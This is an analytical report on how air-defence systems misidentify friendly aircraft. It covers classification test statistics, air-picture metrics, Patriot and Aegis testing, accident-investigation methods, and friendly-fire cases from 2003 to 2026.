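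The objection is convincing for large attacks, such as the one with eight missiles, in which nobody had time to examine a track. Human judgement has to come earlier, when the commander clears the airspace and sets limits on automatic fire. Hawley also accepts a high level of automation against large missile attacks.

When alarms come one at a time, a few seconds can be enough for a check the crew has prepared. If planners have already marked the return corridors and listed the aircraft still due, an operator can compare a track with them in perhaps five seconds. Suppose this check catches half of the four false alarms in the example and wrongly rejects 2% of the nine missiles. It then avoids losses of 4 × 0.5 × 100 = 200 and adds losses of 9 × 0.02 × 300 = 54.

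Commanders can test how well their crews catch classification errors by inserting false labels into exercises without warning and counting how many the crews reject. If a crew approves nearly all the false labels, the commander should treat the weapon as automatic when choosing its mode, even though a person presses the button.

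## Testing the classification chain before it is used

Inserting false labels into an exercise measures how many of them a crew will catch. Before anyone fires on the equipment's labels, testers also have to measure how often it produces false ones. The test should cover the radar, tracking software, classifier, IFF, data link and crew together, because most of the false engagements described so far involved faults in several of them.

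### Counting errors by class

Testers first define the errors that could cause a false engagement or a missed threat. They then send objects of known type past the sensor and count the labels it assigns. In a hypothetical test, 9,800 of the 10,000 objects are friendly aircraft.

| True type | Labelled aircraft | Labelled ballistic missile | Labelled anti-radiation missile | No type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
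| Friendly aircraft | 9,700 | 10 | 20 | 70 | 9,800 |
| Ballistic missile | 5 | 90 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Anti-radiation missile | 30 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 100 |

Let N be the number of objects, Nᵢ the number whose true type is i, and nₖᵢ the number of type k that receive label i. Then

missed-label rate for type i = (Nᵢ − nᵢᵢ) ÷ Nᵢ

false-label rate for type i = (sum of nₖᵢ over every other type k) ÷ (N − Nᵢ).

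For anti-radiation missiles, the missed-label rate is 40% and the false-label rate is 21 ÷ 9,900, or 0.21%. For ballistic missiles, the rates are 10% and 0.10%.

The overall accuracy is 98.5%, but software that labelled every object an aircraft would score 98.0% and miss every missile. Overall accuracy also gives all errors the same weight, even though the 30 aircraft labelled as missiles could be shot down and the 70 without a type only took up some of the operators' time. If aircraft were labelled as missiles at the same rate, the 41,000 sorties of the 2003 campaign would have produced about 126 false missile labels.

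Testers should tabulate error rates for each true type instead of reporting the share of missile labels that are correct, because that share depends on the base rate of missiles. Commanders can then apply the base rate for their own area. Testers should also report error rates for each true identity in a second table, and check the calibration of any trained classifier.

### Realistic traffic and a known truth

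The friendly traffic has to include the aircraft that most resemble targets, such as fighters descending to land, damaged aircraft off their planned route and aircraft with dead transponders. Such traffic is hard to assemble. According to *Integrated Fires Test Campaign (IFTC)*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), the Army does not have enough fixed-wing aircraft for operational tests of its air defences and needs support from the Air Force and Navy.

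Each test aircraft carries a recorder that logs its satellite-derived position. Afterwards, scoring software matches every track to the nearest real object within a set distance, which affects how an error appears in the results. If a launcher were misaligned like the one at Bidkaneh, an airliner's track would lie 19 km from its true position. With a limit of 2 km, the software would record one untracked airliner and one track with no object, and the table of wrong identities would not include the airliner.

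Testers then break the results down by type, range, direction of flight and equipment fault. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend judging radar image classifiers separately on accuracy, performance with new conditions and sensors, and robustness to interference. In the invented test, the 30 aircraft labelled as missiles might be distributed as follows.

| Flight path | Transponder | Aircraft | Labelled as missiles | Rate |
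|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Working | 8,800 | 4 | 0.05% |
| Level | Silent | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Descending towards the radar | Working | 560 | 12 | 2.1% |
| Descending towards the radar | Silent | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The average rate is 0.31%, but an aircraft in the position of the Tornado over Kuwait would have a 30% chance of being labeled a missile.

### Measuring the shared air picture

A classifier can pass this test while the network around it duplicates, drops or swaps tracks. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) sets out standard US measures for the air picture as a whole. Suppose that at one moment there are J objects in the area, and a unit tracks J_T of them. The unit's screen can show N tracks, of which N_A match a real object. Of the tracked objects, J_U have no identity yet and J_C have the correct one.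 The main measures are

- completeness = J_T ÷ J
- ambiguity = N_A ÷ J_T, the average number of tracks per tracked object
- spurious tracks = (N − N_A) ÷ N
- completeness of identity = (J_T − J_U) ÷ J_T
- correctness of identity = J_C ÷ J_T.

Ambiguity and spurious tracks together measure the clarity of the picture, which is perfect when they equal 1 and 0.

For example, a ship tracks 48 of 50 objects and shows 52 tracks, two of which match no object. Its completeness is 96%, its ambiguity is 1.04 (50 matched tracks ÷ 48 tracked objects), and 3.8% of its tracks are spurious. The task force scores identity separately for friendly, neutral and hostile objects. An object's identity counts as ambiguous if one of its tracks has the correct identity and another has a wrong one.

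| True identity | Tracked | Correct | Not identified | Wrong | Ambiguous | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 38 | 36 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| Neutral | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Hostile | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| All | 48 | 41 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 85% |

The ship identified 44 of the 48 objects, or 92%. Dividing correctness by completeness of identity gives the share of assigned identities that are correct, which is 41 ÷ 44, or 93%. The ship does well with friends and badly with airliners and enemies, but the bottom row, like overall accuracy, mostly reflects the largest group.

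Continuity measures how often an object's track number changes. The track number of the airliner that the Vincennes shot down changed once within seven minutes. Commonality is the share of tracks that every unit holds with the same number, position and identity. White's F/A-18 would have lowered commonality, because the E-3 showed the jet as friendly and Patriot showed it as unknown. Masinsin scored the joint air-defence system on several such measures in *The Single Integrated Air Picture*.

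Two of the scoring rules can hide dangerous errors. An object's identity counts as correct if at least one of its tracks has the right identity and none has a wrong one, and "unknown" does not count as wrong. In the earlier example of the misaligned radar, the friendly fighter has one track labelled friend and a duplicate labelled unknown. The crew might fire at the duplicate, but the fighter's identity would still score as correct, and the problem would show up only in the ambiguity measure.

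The task force also averages the scores over time. If a friendly aircraft is on the screen for two hours and is labeled hostile for 20 seconds of its descent, its correctness score is 99.7%. Testers should therefore also count every false hostile label that lasts long enough for the crew or computer to fire.

All these measures require a known truth. In a live exercise with uncontrolled airliners nearby, testers may be unable to tell whether an unexplained track is an aircraft or a false track. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force suggests comparing the units' pictures when the truth is unknown. This can reveal disagreements between units, but not an error they all share.

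### How many clean tracks are enough

False missile labels on friendly aircraft may be so rare that a test finds none. If each track has a probability e of a wrong label, the chance that n independent tracks are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

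upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Even if a system classifies 3,000 friendly tracks in a test without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 41 wrong labels in 41,000 sorties. A few errors in the test would raise that upper limit quickly.

| Errors in 3,000 tracks | 95% upper bound | Wrong labels this allows in 41,000 sorties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 |
| 1 | 1 in 630 | 65 |
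| 2 | 1 in 480 | 86 |

The true error rate may be far below the bound, but the test cannot show that. A system with one error per 10,000 tracks would produce a clean test 74% of the time, and one with one error per 100,000 tracks, 97% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean tracks.

The formula also requires independent tracks. Tracks from the same flight are not independent, because they share an aircraft, a route and a transponder. A common correction divides the number of tracks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tracks per flight and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If 30 flights produce 100 tracks each and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 tracks are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.1%. In the worst case, where all the tracks from a flight are right or wrong together, the test amounts to 30 trials and the bound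 is about 10%.

Small groups have the same problem. If engineers tighten the missile rule and the new version correctly labels all 40 silent, descending aircraft in the test, its true error rate for such aircraft could still be as high as 7%.

### Simulation, recordings and deliberate faults

Testers cannot fly 300,000 aircraft past a battery, so they need other sources of tracks. The cheapest is a computer model of the whole battle. A hardware-in-the-loop test costs more, but it feeds simulated signals to the weapon's real computers and consoles and so includes the software that crews will use. The SIAP task force recommends combining these methods with the few live exercises that budgets allow, and adjusting the simulations to match the live results.

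A million simulated tracks without a classification error put an upper bound of three in a million on the error rate, but only for the conditions simulated. If the simulated transponders never fail, the bound does not apply to aircraft whose transponders have failed. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that live tests cannot cover every combat situation, but calls for rigorous statistical comparison of simulations with physical tests. Suppose a simulator predicts that 2% of descending aircraft will be labelled missiles, but nine of 100 are in live tests. If the prediction were right, the chance of nine or more errors would be less than one in 1,000, so the simulator's results for descending aircraft are unusable.

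Recorded data come from real aircraft, weather and interference. A battery can also run its classifier with firing disabled while ordinary traffic passes. Ten batteries that each observe 1,000 flights a day would collect 300,000 recordings in a month, but most would be of airliners in normal flight, and few or none would contain enemy missiles. A replay also cannot respond to new software that points the radar beam differently, because it contains only the echoes that the old software collected.

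Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of the system to see what happens to the labels. Testers can rotate a radar's north reference by one degree, delay position reports by a minute, switch off transponders or stop valid Mode 5 replies from reaching the display. Stopping the Mode 5 replies would have reproduced one of the Gettysburg's faults. The system passes if the labels remain correct or the crew receives a clear warning. The method covers only faults that testers think of, and few would have thought of IFF tracks that appear as spirals.

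A fault may also be harmful only in combination with another condition, as when an aircraft with a silent transponder is descending to land. Five conditions with two settings each (transponder, flight path, range, alignment and data link) give 32 combinations. Testers can run only the 16 in which an even number of conditions have the worse setting. These tests still show the separate effects of each condition and each pair, provided that combinations of three or more add little further effect. DOT&E advocates such statistical planning because it yields more information from limited test resources.

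### Patriot's tests before and after 2003

Patriot had misclassified tracks in operational tests before 2003, but Hawley gives no dates or error rates for those tests. His account therefore doesn't show whether they had revealed the specific errors that led Patriot to shoot down the Tornado and the F/A-18.

His review of some 20 years of assessments and test reports explains why the findings had so little effect on crews. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, such as better automatic recognition. Reviewers often dismissed operators' difficulties as training issues that could be fixed later, but mostly they were not. The assessments relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews, but operators who are new to a system's functions may not know what they are missing.

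The Army also assumed that operators would compensate for the known classification errors, but never tested that assumption. If the computer mislabels one aircraft in 1,000 over 41,000 flights, there would be about four false engagements if crews catch 90% of the errors and about 33 if they catch only 20%. A test with 40 inserted false labels would have given a rough estimate of the catch rate. If crews caught 30 of them, for example, the true rate would probably lie between 59% and 87%.

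Hawley also describes an administrative gap when the Army tested its next major software version. If a test revealed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to submit a "get well" plan, which an independent evaluator monitored. If the fault lay in training, the evaluator could inform the responsible commands but believed it had no authority to demand a plan. A finding that crews needed to learn about misclassification could therefore go unaddressed.

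**The Build 6 test**

The new version, Post-Deployment Build 6, was meant to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. The Army tested it mainly between August and November 2006 and did further simulator runs early in 2007. DOT&E described the test in two annual reports with the same title, *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*.

In three flight tests, Patriot hit two ballistic missile targets and a cruise missile target. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. None of these shots tested whether Patriot would avoid firing at a friendly aircraft. Hawley, whose team evaluated soldiers' performance in the test, writes that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". Those conditions included dropped tracks, wrongly associated tracks and lost network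 connections, much as in 2003.

DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2007 does not mention friendly fire, but records "mixed performance against cruise missiles and aircraft". It agrees with Hawley that some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. It also describes limits that bear directly on the 2003 shootdowns:

- **One simulator.** The Army could load only one battery at a time with simulated targets, so it could not recreate two batteries and a command post reinforcing each other's mistake, as at Karbala.
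- **No IFF or jamming.** DOT&E had recommended in 2006 that the simulators model both, and the Army had not yet done it.
- **Too little variety in the air.** A 2005 recommendation to test during exercises with many types of aircraft also remained open.
- **No anti-radiation missile.** The Army had still not flown a required test against a realistic one, more than four years after Patriot mistook a Tornado for such a missile. It had obtained a target through the Navy, but a higher-priority project took it.

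Poor crew training weakened the results further. Hawley's team saw crews complete their training events without reaching the required performance. When a poorly trained crew fires at a friendly aircraft, testers cannot separate the effects of the software from those of the training. Planners responded by rewriting parts of the test to suit the crews. Hawley calls this a "hollow test", a Government Accountability Office (GAO) term for a test that meets the requirement to hold one but adds little knowledge.

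Hawley recalls "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, with a promise to fix the problems later. The Army's request for that release mostly ignored the training and performance problems. Hawley was defending his own team's findings, but later tests support him on training. After the test of Build 8, which ended in November 2017, DOT&E reported that training was still inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in the tests of Builds 6, 6.5 and 7. DOT&E nevertheless wrote that the Army had enough favourable data to field Build 8. The detailed results are classified.

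### Recent Pentagon tests

The Army is now connecting Patriot to IBCS, a command network that combines data from several kinds of radar. It completed the network's initial operational test in October 2022, but the evaluation is classified, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. In its report for 2024, DOT&E still asked the Army to finish correcting the faults found in that test and demonstrate the fixes.

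A November 2023 test of IBCS with LTAMDS, a new radar for Patriot's missiles, included three days of simulation and four days with live aircraft and no opposition. It used one radar, one command post and four simulated launchers. No other service took part, so the test could not show whether tracks from Air Force or Navy sensors would match the Army's. DOT&E judged the test inadequate for assessing the radar's effectiveness because the simulation tools were immature and unaccredited.

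The problem recurred in a longer test from July to December 2024. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* explains that the simulation's accreditation was not valid for that test. The test therefore did not show how effective the radar is against ballistic missiles or how well it can survive anti-radiation missiles, the two types that Patriot confused with aircraft in 2003. It provided useful data on aircraft and cruise missiles, but those results are classified. The Army plans to send two specially configured radars to Guam in fiscal year 2027. The units reserved for testing in 2026 also differ from the version it intends to mass-produce, so that version will need its own test.

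DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* describes tracking exercises that the cruiser Chosin ran in March 2025, some with the destroyer Mustin. The exercises revealed performance issues in Aegis and in the Cooperative Engagement Capability, the network that had failed to match IFF information to tracks on the Gettysburg three months earlier. DOT&E does not say whether these issues affected identification. Mechanical and electrical problems on the Chosin shortened the test.

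There is even less public evidence on defences against drones. An Army launcher designed to stop drones and cruise missiles showed "some capability against its intended threat set" in 2024, according to DOT&E, which wants more tests before full production. In July 2025 DOT&E stopped overseeing a vehicle-mounted anti-drone laser because the Army had dropped its plans to make the prototype a formal programme.

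The public reports on IBCS, the new radar and Aegis contain no identification error rates. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could exploit a known weakness, but it also prevents allied pilots and civil aviation authorities from judging the risk. The Pentagon could publish the number of friendly tracks tested and the upper bound on false hostile labels without revealing which flight paths cause them.

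### Deciding what a result permits

Setting the acceptance criteria before the test makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards. Testers can derive a limit on wrong labels from the number of false engagements a commander would accept. If friendly aircraft make N flights, the computer mislabels a share e of them, and crews catch a share r of the errors, the expected number of false engagements is N × e × (1 − r). With 41,000 flights, r = 50% and a limit of 0.5 false engagements, e must be no higher than one in 41,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 123,000 independent tracks with no wrong labels. By comparison, 29 correct labels in 29 trials are enough to show with the same confidence that the system recognises at least 90% of missiles.

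A test that allows no errors can reject good systems. To have a 90% chance of passing the 123,000-track test, a system needs a true error rate of about one in 1.2 million. A test with 318,000 tracks could allow up to three errors and give the same assurance. A system with a true error rate of one in 200,000 would pass that test 92% of the time.

The criteria should also state what each kind of failure means for the weapon's use. The following scheme is one possibility.

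| Test result | Decision |
|---|---|
| An ordinary manoeuvre, such as a landing descent, repeatedly produces missile labels | Block firing on that label until a correction passes |
| The error rate is acceptable only if crews catch some of the errors, and the test shows that they do | Allow semi-automatic mode only |
| Ballistic missile labels meet the limit, but anti-radiation missile labels do not | Allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles only |
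| An IFF or alignment fault produces wrong labels without a warning | Block automatic mode; require regular checks against a known friend |
| Testers have no valid evidence for a type | Use the sensor for surveillance, not for firing at that type |
| Crews do not reach the required standard | Delay use by those crews; require a dated training plan |

An urgent threat can justify using a weapon before testing is complete, because leaving a base undefended is also dangerous. Permission for early use should cover only the types and modes that have passed testing, and should expire on a set date.

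Any change to the classification software, a model's weights, the radar or the data link requires a retest, though not always a full one. Testers can replay the same 100,000 recorded tracks through the old and new software and examine only those whose labels differ. Suppose 60 labels differ, and the new version corrects 45 errors but mislabels 15 tracks that the old version got right. That is 30 fewer errors overall, but if all 15 new errors are missile labels on aircraft approaching one airport, the new version should not go into service there.

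Repeating a failed test until the system passes is invalid because a faulty system can eventually pass by chance. A system that mislabels one aircraft in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 3,000 clean tracks. If its developers make five attempts, with trivial changes and fresh tracks each time, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once. The final report should therefore list every attempt, and developers should correct the cause of each failure before testing again.

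## Investigating a wrong engagement and repairing its causes

Tests miss some faults, which are discovered only when a crew fires at the wrong object. Investigators must then work out what happened from whatever the equipment recorded. The armed forces must also correct the cause in every other unit with the same equipment, rules or training.

### The records an investigator needs

| Record | What it helps to establish |
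|---|---|
| Raw detections | Whether the radar measured the real object in the right place |
| Track histories, with every change of number | Whether a label moved from one aircraft to another |
| IFF questions and replies | Whether a silence began in the aircraft, the interrogator or the display |
| Display states | What each operator could see at each moment |
| Voice circuits | Who gave a warning, and who could have heard it |
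| Software versions, settings and model weights | Whether engineers can reproduce the label |

Missing records can leave questions about a wrong engagement unanswered for decades. Nobody recovered a record of what the captain's console on the Vincennes displayed in 1988, so the story of the changed track number remains unproved.

A radar that reports 5,000 detections a second, at 40 bytes each, produces about 17 gigabytes of data a day. The echoes from which the software extracts those detections would fill 52 terabytes a day, at 150 million samples a second and 4 bytes per sample. A battery could keep only the last 30 minutes of echoes, about 1.1 terabytes, and overwrite older data. Every launch should then lock the recording automatically, because a crew that believes it has just destroyed a missile has no reason to save the recording.

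In a friendly-fire case, each party holds part of the record. According to McCarthy, the British and American inquiries into the loss of the Tornado over Kuwait in 2003 ran in parallel and shared information openly. Investigators had the aircraft's flight data recorder, and the Patriot battery also had a recorder.

Investigators also need to put the recordings on a common clock. Suppose the combat system logs a launch at 14:02:06 and the voice recorder logs a call to cease fire at 14:02:10, so the call appears to have come four seconds after the launch. Investigators then compare several events that both machines captured and find that the voice recorder's clock is nine seconds ahead of the combat system's. The call therefore came at 14:02:01, five seconds before the launch, and the inquiry has to ask why nobody acted on it.

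### Replaying the event

In an invented case, a battery has shot down a friendly fighter that was descending to land. Investigators can run the recorded detections through the same version of the software and compare each step's output with the fighter's true path. They also have to check whether each step worked correctly on the input it received, because one early fault can make every later output wrong.

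| Step | What the recordings show | Correct for its input? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Echoes within 40 metres of the fighter's true position | Yes |
| Tracking | One unbroken track in the right place | Yes |
| IFF | A valid reply arrives, but the software does not attach it to the track | No |
| Type | Speed and dive angle fall just inside the limits for an anti-radiation missile | Yes, but the limits are wide |
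| Identity | A missile label and no attached reply produce a hostile label | Yes |
| Crew | The crew fires in self-defence after 50 seconds | Yes, under its orders |

The first wrong step is the IFF software's failure to attach the reply. To find out which repairs would have changed the outcome, the investigators change one thing at a time and run the replay 100 times, with slightly different random noise in each run.

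| Change | Runs that end in a hostile label |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Attach the IFF reply | 0 |
| Narrow the missile limits | 3 |
| Attach replies correctly, but give the fighter a dead transponder | 96 |

The last row shows why investigators should keep looking after they find the first wrong step. As in the Tornado case, repairing the IFF fault alone would leave the wide limits in place. If the unchanged replay had produced a hostile label in only two runs, the investigators would have to consider a rare coincidence or an unrecorded cause.

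Investigators can rerun the software, but they can't retest the original crew, whose members now know what the target was. They can instead put other crews in a simulator with the same screens and radio calls. If 14 of 20 crews also fire, then probably between 46% and 88% of all similar crews would, and replacing the original crew would do little to prevent another wrong engagement.

### The last human error and the system around it

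Investigators who work backwards from the launch reach the crew first and can easily stop there. Crew error does not explain the Tornado case, because both countries concluded that the Patriot crew had followed its rules.

McCarthy's thesis applies STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process), a method developed by his supervisor, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation limits what the level below may do and needs feedback on whether those limits are working. Each controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a model of the situation. Accidents typically happen when that model no longer matches reality and the controller acts unsafely, too late or not at all.

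The version for accident investigation, CAST, has nine steps. The analyst defines the hazard and the constraints that should prevent it, identifies who was responsible for enforcing each one, and sets out the events. The analyst then examines the equipment and each higher level of command, asking why each level's decisions seemed reasonable at the time. The last steps cover communication, gradual changes in risk, and recommendations.

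| Level | Weakness that McCarthy identified | Mistaken belief he attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | It relied on encrypted Mode 4 alone to recognise friends | Mode 4 would be enough |
| Battalion headquarters | It let the battery work without a data link and sent no narrower missile criteria | Possibly that IFF would still identify friends |
| RAF air wing | It tested only Mode 4 on the ground, and nobody confirmed a reply in flight | The transponder worked, and someone would report a fault |
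| Land and air commands | They did not coordinate flights with missile units | None given |
| Combined headquarters in Qatar | Its policies on IFF checks and shared airspace were incomplete | A check on the ground was sufficient |

**What the thesis adds**

The RAF board had already criticised the missile classification criteria as too wide. McCarthy identifies people who could have narrowed them before the shootdown. Although the data link was down, battalion headquarters could have passed narrower criteria by voice through the neighbouring battery, and the crew could have typed them in. That relay would have been too slow for checking the Tornado's identity in the minute before firing.

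McCarthy also asks why nobody noticed earlier that the Tornado wasn't responding to IFF. A British Rapier missile unit normally checked the IFF of departing aircraft, but it neither reported the Tornado nor logged a fault. He suggests that the unit's equipment may have failed, or that its crew may not have interrogated the aircraft or may have overlooked the missing reply. The published reports mention no check by an air traffic or airborne controller during the rest of the mission. He recommends a check whenever an aircraft passes to a new controller. If each of three checks had an independent 80% chance of exposing a failed transponder, together they would catch 99.2% of those that failed before the first check, but none that failed after the last.

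Another recommendation is to have someone with a separate copy of the codes check the ones loaded into a transponder. A ground crew that tests the transponder with the codes it has just loaded can confirm that the equipment works, but not that the codes are right.

McCarthy treats the battery's isolation as a deliberate decision. Its communications equipment was late, and commanders accepted the smaller air picture so that the battery could protect the troops at Camp Doha. He recommends conditions that a battery must meet before operating alone, such as having all IFF modes working. He also points out that the land and air commands had exchanged liaison officers. Coordination failed anyway, although their joint headquarters had the authority to impose it.

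**How far the analysis can be trusted**

McCarthy worked from the published British summary and the Defense Science Board's report, without new interviews or recordings. His account of what the battalion believed is therefore conjecture, and he words it as such. He could not explain why the liaison officers failed to coordinate the two commands.

The thesis also differs less from the official inquiries than it implies. The RAF board had already identified factors ranging from a power failure to airspace planning, rather than looking for one culprit. McCarthy's main contribution is to connect each weakness to a level of command and to show where feedback was missing. CAST does not estimate how much each repair would reduce the risk, so commanders with limited time and money would still need replays and tests to choose among his recommendations.

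An investigation can hold individuals responsible and also look for wider causes. The Gettysburg investigation held the captain responsible for firing at two American jets in 2024, but also found that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the decision, according to TWZ. These two purposes can conflict during interviews, since a sailor who expects punishment has good reason to say little. The US Air Force therefore runs a safety investigation, in which it promises witnesses confidentiality, and a separate investigation for the public and for legal purposes.

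### Kuwait, 2 March 2026

At about 07:00 local time on 2 March, the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake, but did not say whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft.

The next day, TWZ relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on three people familiar with initial reports, that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down the jets. TWZ could not confirm the account but thought it fitted the damage to one of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites other unnamed sources, who said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six people suggested the jets were hit from behind,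 probably by heat-seeking missiles with small warheads. Video appeared to show one jet spinning down with its tail on fire and both vertical fins missing.

On 24 March, President Donald Trump seemed to contradict these reports. MEAWW's *Trump reveals US Patriot missiles downed 3 American F-15 jets over Kuwait* says he confirmed the use of Patriots, but it quotes him saying only "They shot down three planes with our missiles." Kuwait's F/A-18s also carry American missiles, so the quotation fits either account.

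Iran has offered a third version. In June, state television interviewed pilots who said they had bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports their claim that confusion after the raid led a Kuwaiti pilot to fire at the F-15Es. The raid is plausible. NBC News had reported an Iranian F-5 attack on the base in April, citing US officials, and the retired general Glen VanHerck spoke of it as fact in August. But Trevithick, who reported VanHerck's remarks for TWZ, found no official US confirmation. The pilots dated the raid to 1 March, the second day of the war. Without exact times, nobody can tell whether Kuwaiti crews were still reacting to it the next morning.

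Kuwaiti forces had reason to expect an attack. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port on 1 March, and Qatari fighters had shot down two Iranian bombers on 2 March. It would have been dangerous for a crew over Kuwait to assume that any aircraft was friendly, as a crew in Iraq could in 2003.

By mid-August, neither government had officially explained the shootdowns. On 5 October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause.

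### Hormuz, 4 December 2026

The F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz is an even more recent case. In a preliminary assessment on 6 December, Central Command attributed the pilot's ejection to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report that a full investigation is under way and that Iranian sources gave conflicting accounts.

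The Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". The new term therefore covers a pilot's mistake, a false label or a broken data link, and does not by itself identify a fault in a sensor or a pilot's aim.

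Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, points out that it is not clear whether anything hit the jet. A pilot can also lose control while dodging a missile that misses. Central Command said the loss followed several Iranian drone and missile attacks, which describes the pressure on the crews but doesn't explain what mistake was made.

### Competing explanations for the two losses

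| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The pilot or crew that fired skipped or misread a check | Cockpit video, voice recordings and the rules of engagement |
| The air picture was fragmented | A friend label on one network while the shooter's display showed none |
| Automation produced or reinforced the mistake | A recorded hostile label, or a weapon that fired without approval |
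| The targeted aircraft sent no valid IFF reply | Its transponder records and other units' interrogations |

Nobody has published such evidence for either loss, so none of these explanations is established. Several could be true together, as they were on the Gettysburg.

Identifying the weapon would narrow the possible causes only slightly. If a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired, Patriot's automatic mode was not the cause, but the pilot could still have relied on a false label from the fighter's own equipment or from a controller. The three losses probably shared a cause, because three independent mistakes in a row are very unlikely, but a pilot's false belief, a missing data link or a software fault could each have affected all three aircraft.

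Commanders can reduce the risk before the inquiry is finished. The former pilot in Air & Space Forces Magazine said the usual sequence is to send an IFF query and then, if there is no friendly reply, identify the aircraft by sight. Requiring both steps for anything that flies like a fighter would help under most of the explanations. It would also give a real Iranian jet more time to attack, so commanders might limit the rule to periods when many American aircraft are returning.

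### Repairs after 2003 and 2024

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army changed the system's software for classifying and matching tracks, gave battalion command posts satellite radios and added friendly-fire cases to its training. Outsiders cannot tell from that description whether the Army also narrowed the criteria for classifying a track as a missile, which the Tornado had met. The 2006 and 2017 tests showed that the repairs to tracking and training were incomplete.

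The IFF problem predated the war. McCarthy, citing the Defense Science Board's report, notes that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, but no robust fix followed. American forces did not replace it with Mode 5 until around 2020.

When the Navy released the Gettysburg investigation in 2025, senior officers told reporters, including TWZ, that the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. It had also started 15 training initiatives under the centre that develops tactics for surface warships. More than 30 warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region, which exposed several software faults. One officer said the IFF fault existed "across the board", not only on cruisers, and indicated that the correction was still in progress.

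The $55 million and the 15 initiatives don't measure how much safer friendly pilots are now. The Navy could easily collect better evidence. The Gettysburg's log averaged 11 Mode 5 failures a day, so a week without one on a repaired ship would be convincing evidence that the repair worked. If the ship was as busy as before, the remaining rate would be below about 0.43 failures a day (3 ÷ 7), with 95% confidence. To test the training, the Navy could insert 40 false labels into exercises before the new courses and 40 after. If crews rejected 20 before and 32 after, the improvement would be 30 percentage points, give or take 20.

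**Faults that came back**

| Fault | Patriot in 2003 | Gettysburg in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IFF did not identify a friend | The Tornado sent no reply | Replies did not appear on the display or match the track |
| People did not know that IFF had failed | The Tornado's crew had no cockpit warning | The new watch had not heard about the faults |
| The unit lacked the shared air picture | The battery's communications equipment had not arrived | Link 16 kept dropping out |
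| Known problems did not reach others | Patriot sites did not share reports of false tracks | The ship did not report its IFF failures to the strike group |
| Flight plans and air defences did not fit together | The return route ignored Patriot positions | The cruiser's team missed the planning for the strike |

The table suggests that the Navy could have learned from the Army's experience. It does not prove that the Army's repairs failed, because the technical causes, services and weapons differ. A new IFF mode can correct the weaknesses of the old one and still leave a crew unaware that its equipment is broken.

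These faults are also common on days when nobody fires on friendly forces, as the Gettysburg's log shows. Investigators who study only disasters may therefore overestimate how often a given fault leads to one. Comparing disasters with near misses and ordinary days would show which combinations of faults are most dangerous.

A repair should count as finished only after it has passed a test. For the Gettysburg's missing replies, engineers could replay the recordings from that night through the corrected software and check that both jets appear as friends. To cover other faults that could stop the replies, they could then block the replies and check that the crew receives a warning.

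### What secrecy keeps outsiders from judging

As with test results, armed forces could publish useful figures on repairs without showing an enemy how to get past their defenses. They could list each recommendation with the date its repair passed testing, and give the percentage by which IFF failures have fallen. Without such figures, allied pilots have to trust that the repairs work.

Either of the two governments involved in the Kuwait case could withhold its part of the record. Kuwait's military said only that the two countries had taken "joint technical measures" after the shootdown. The Congressional Research Service warns that its list of losses could change because of classification and later decisions about who caused a loss. It suggests that Congress consider whether it has enough information.

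The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, a little more than a month after the shootdown, but the released investigation doesn't name him. The Navy also removed the names of the others responsible and any penalties they received. A senior officer told reporters that everyone involved had faced "accountability actions" and that he felt no obligation to publish them. Privacy is a reasonable ground for withholding a junior sailor's name, but the Navy could still publish the number of people it disciplined at each rank. Readers could then see whether the penalties fell mainly on the watch team or also on the commanders who had left it with faulty equipment and too little practice.
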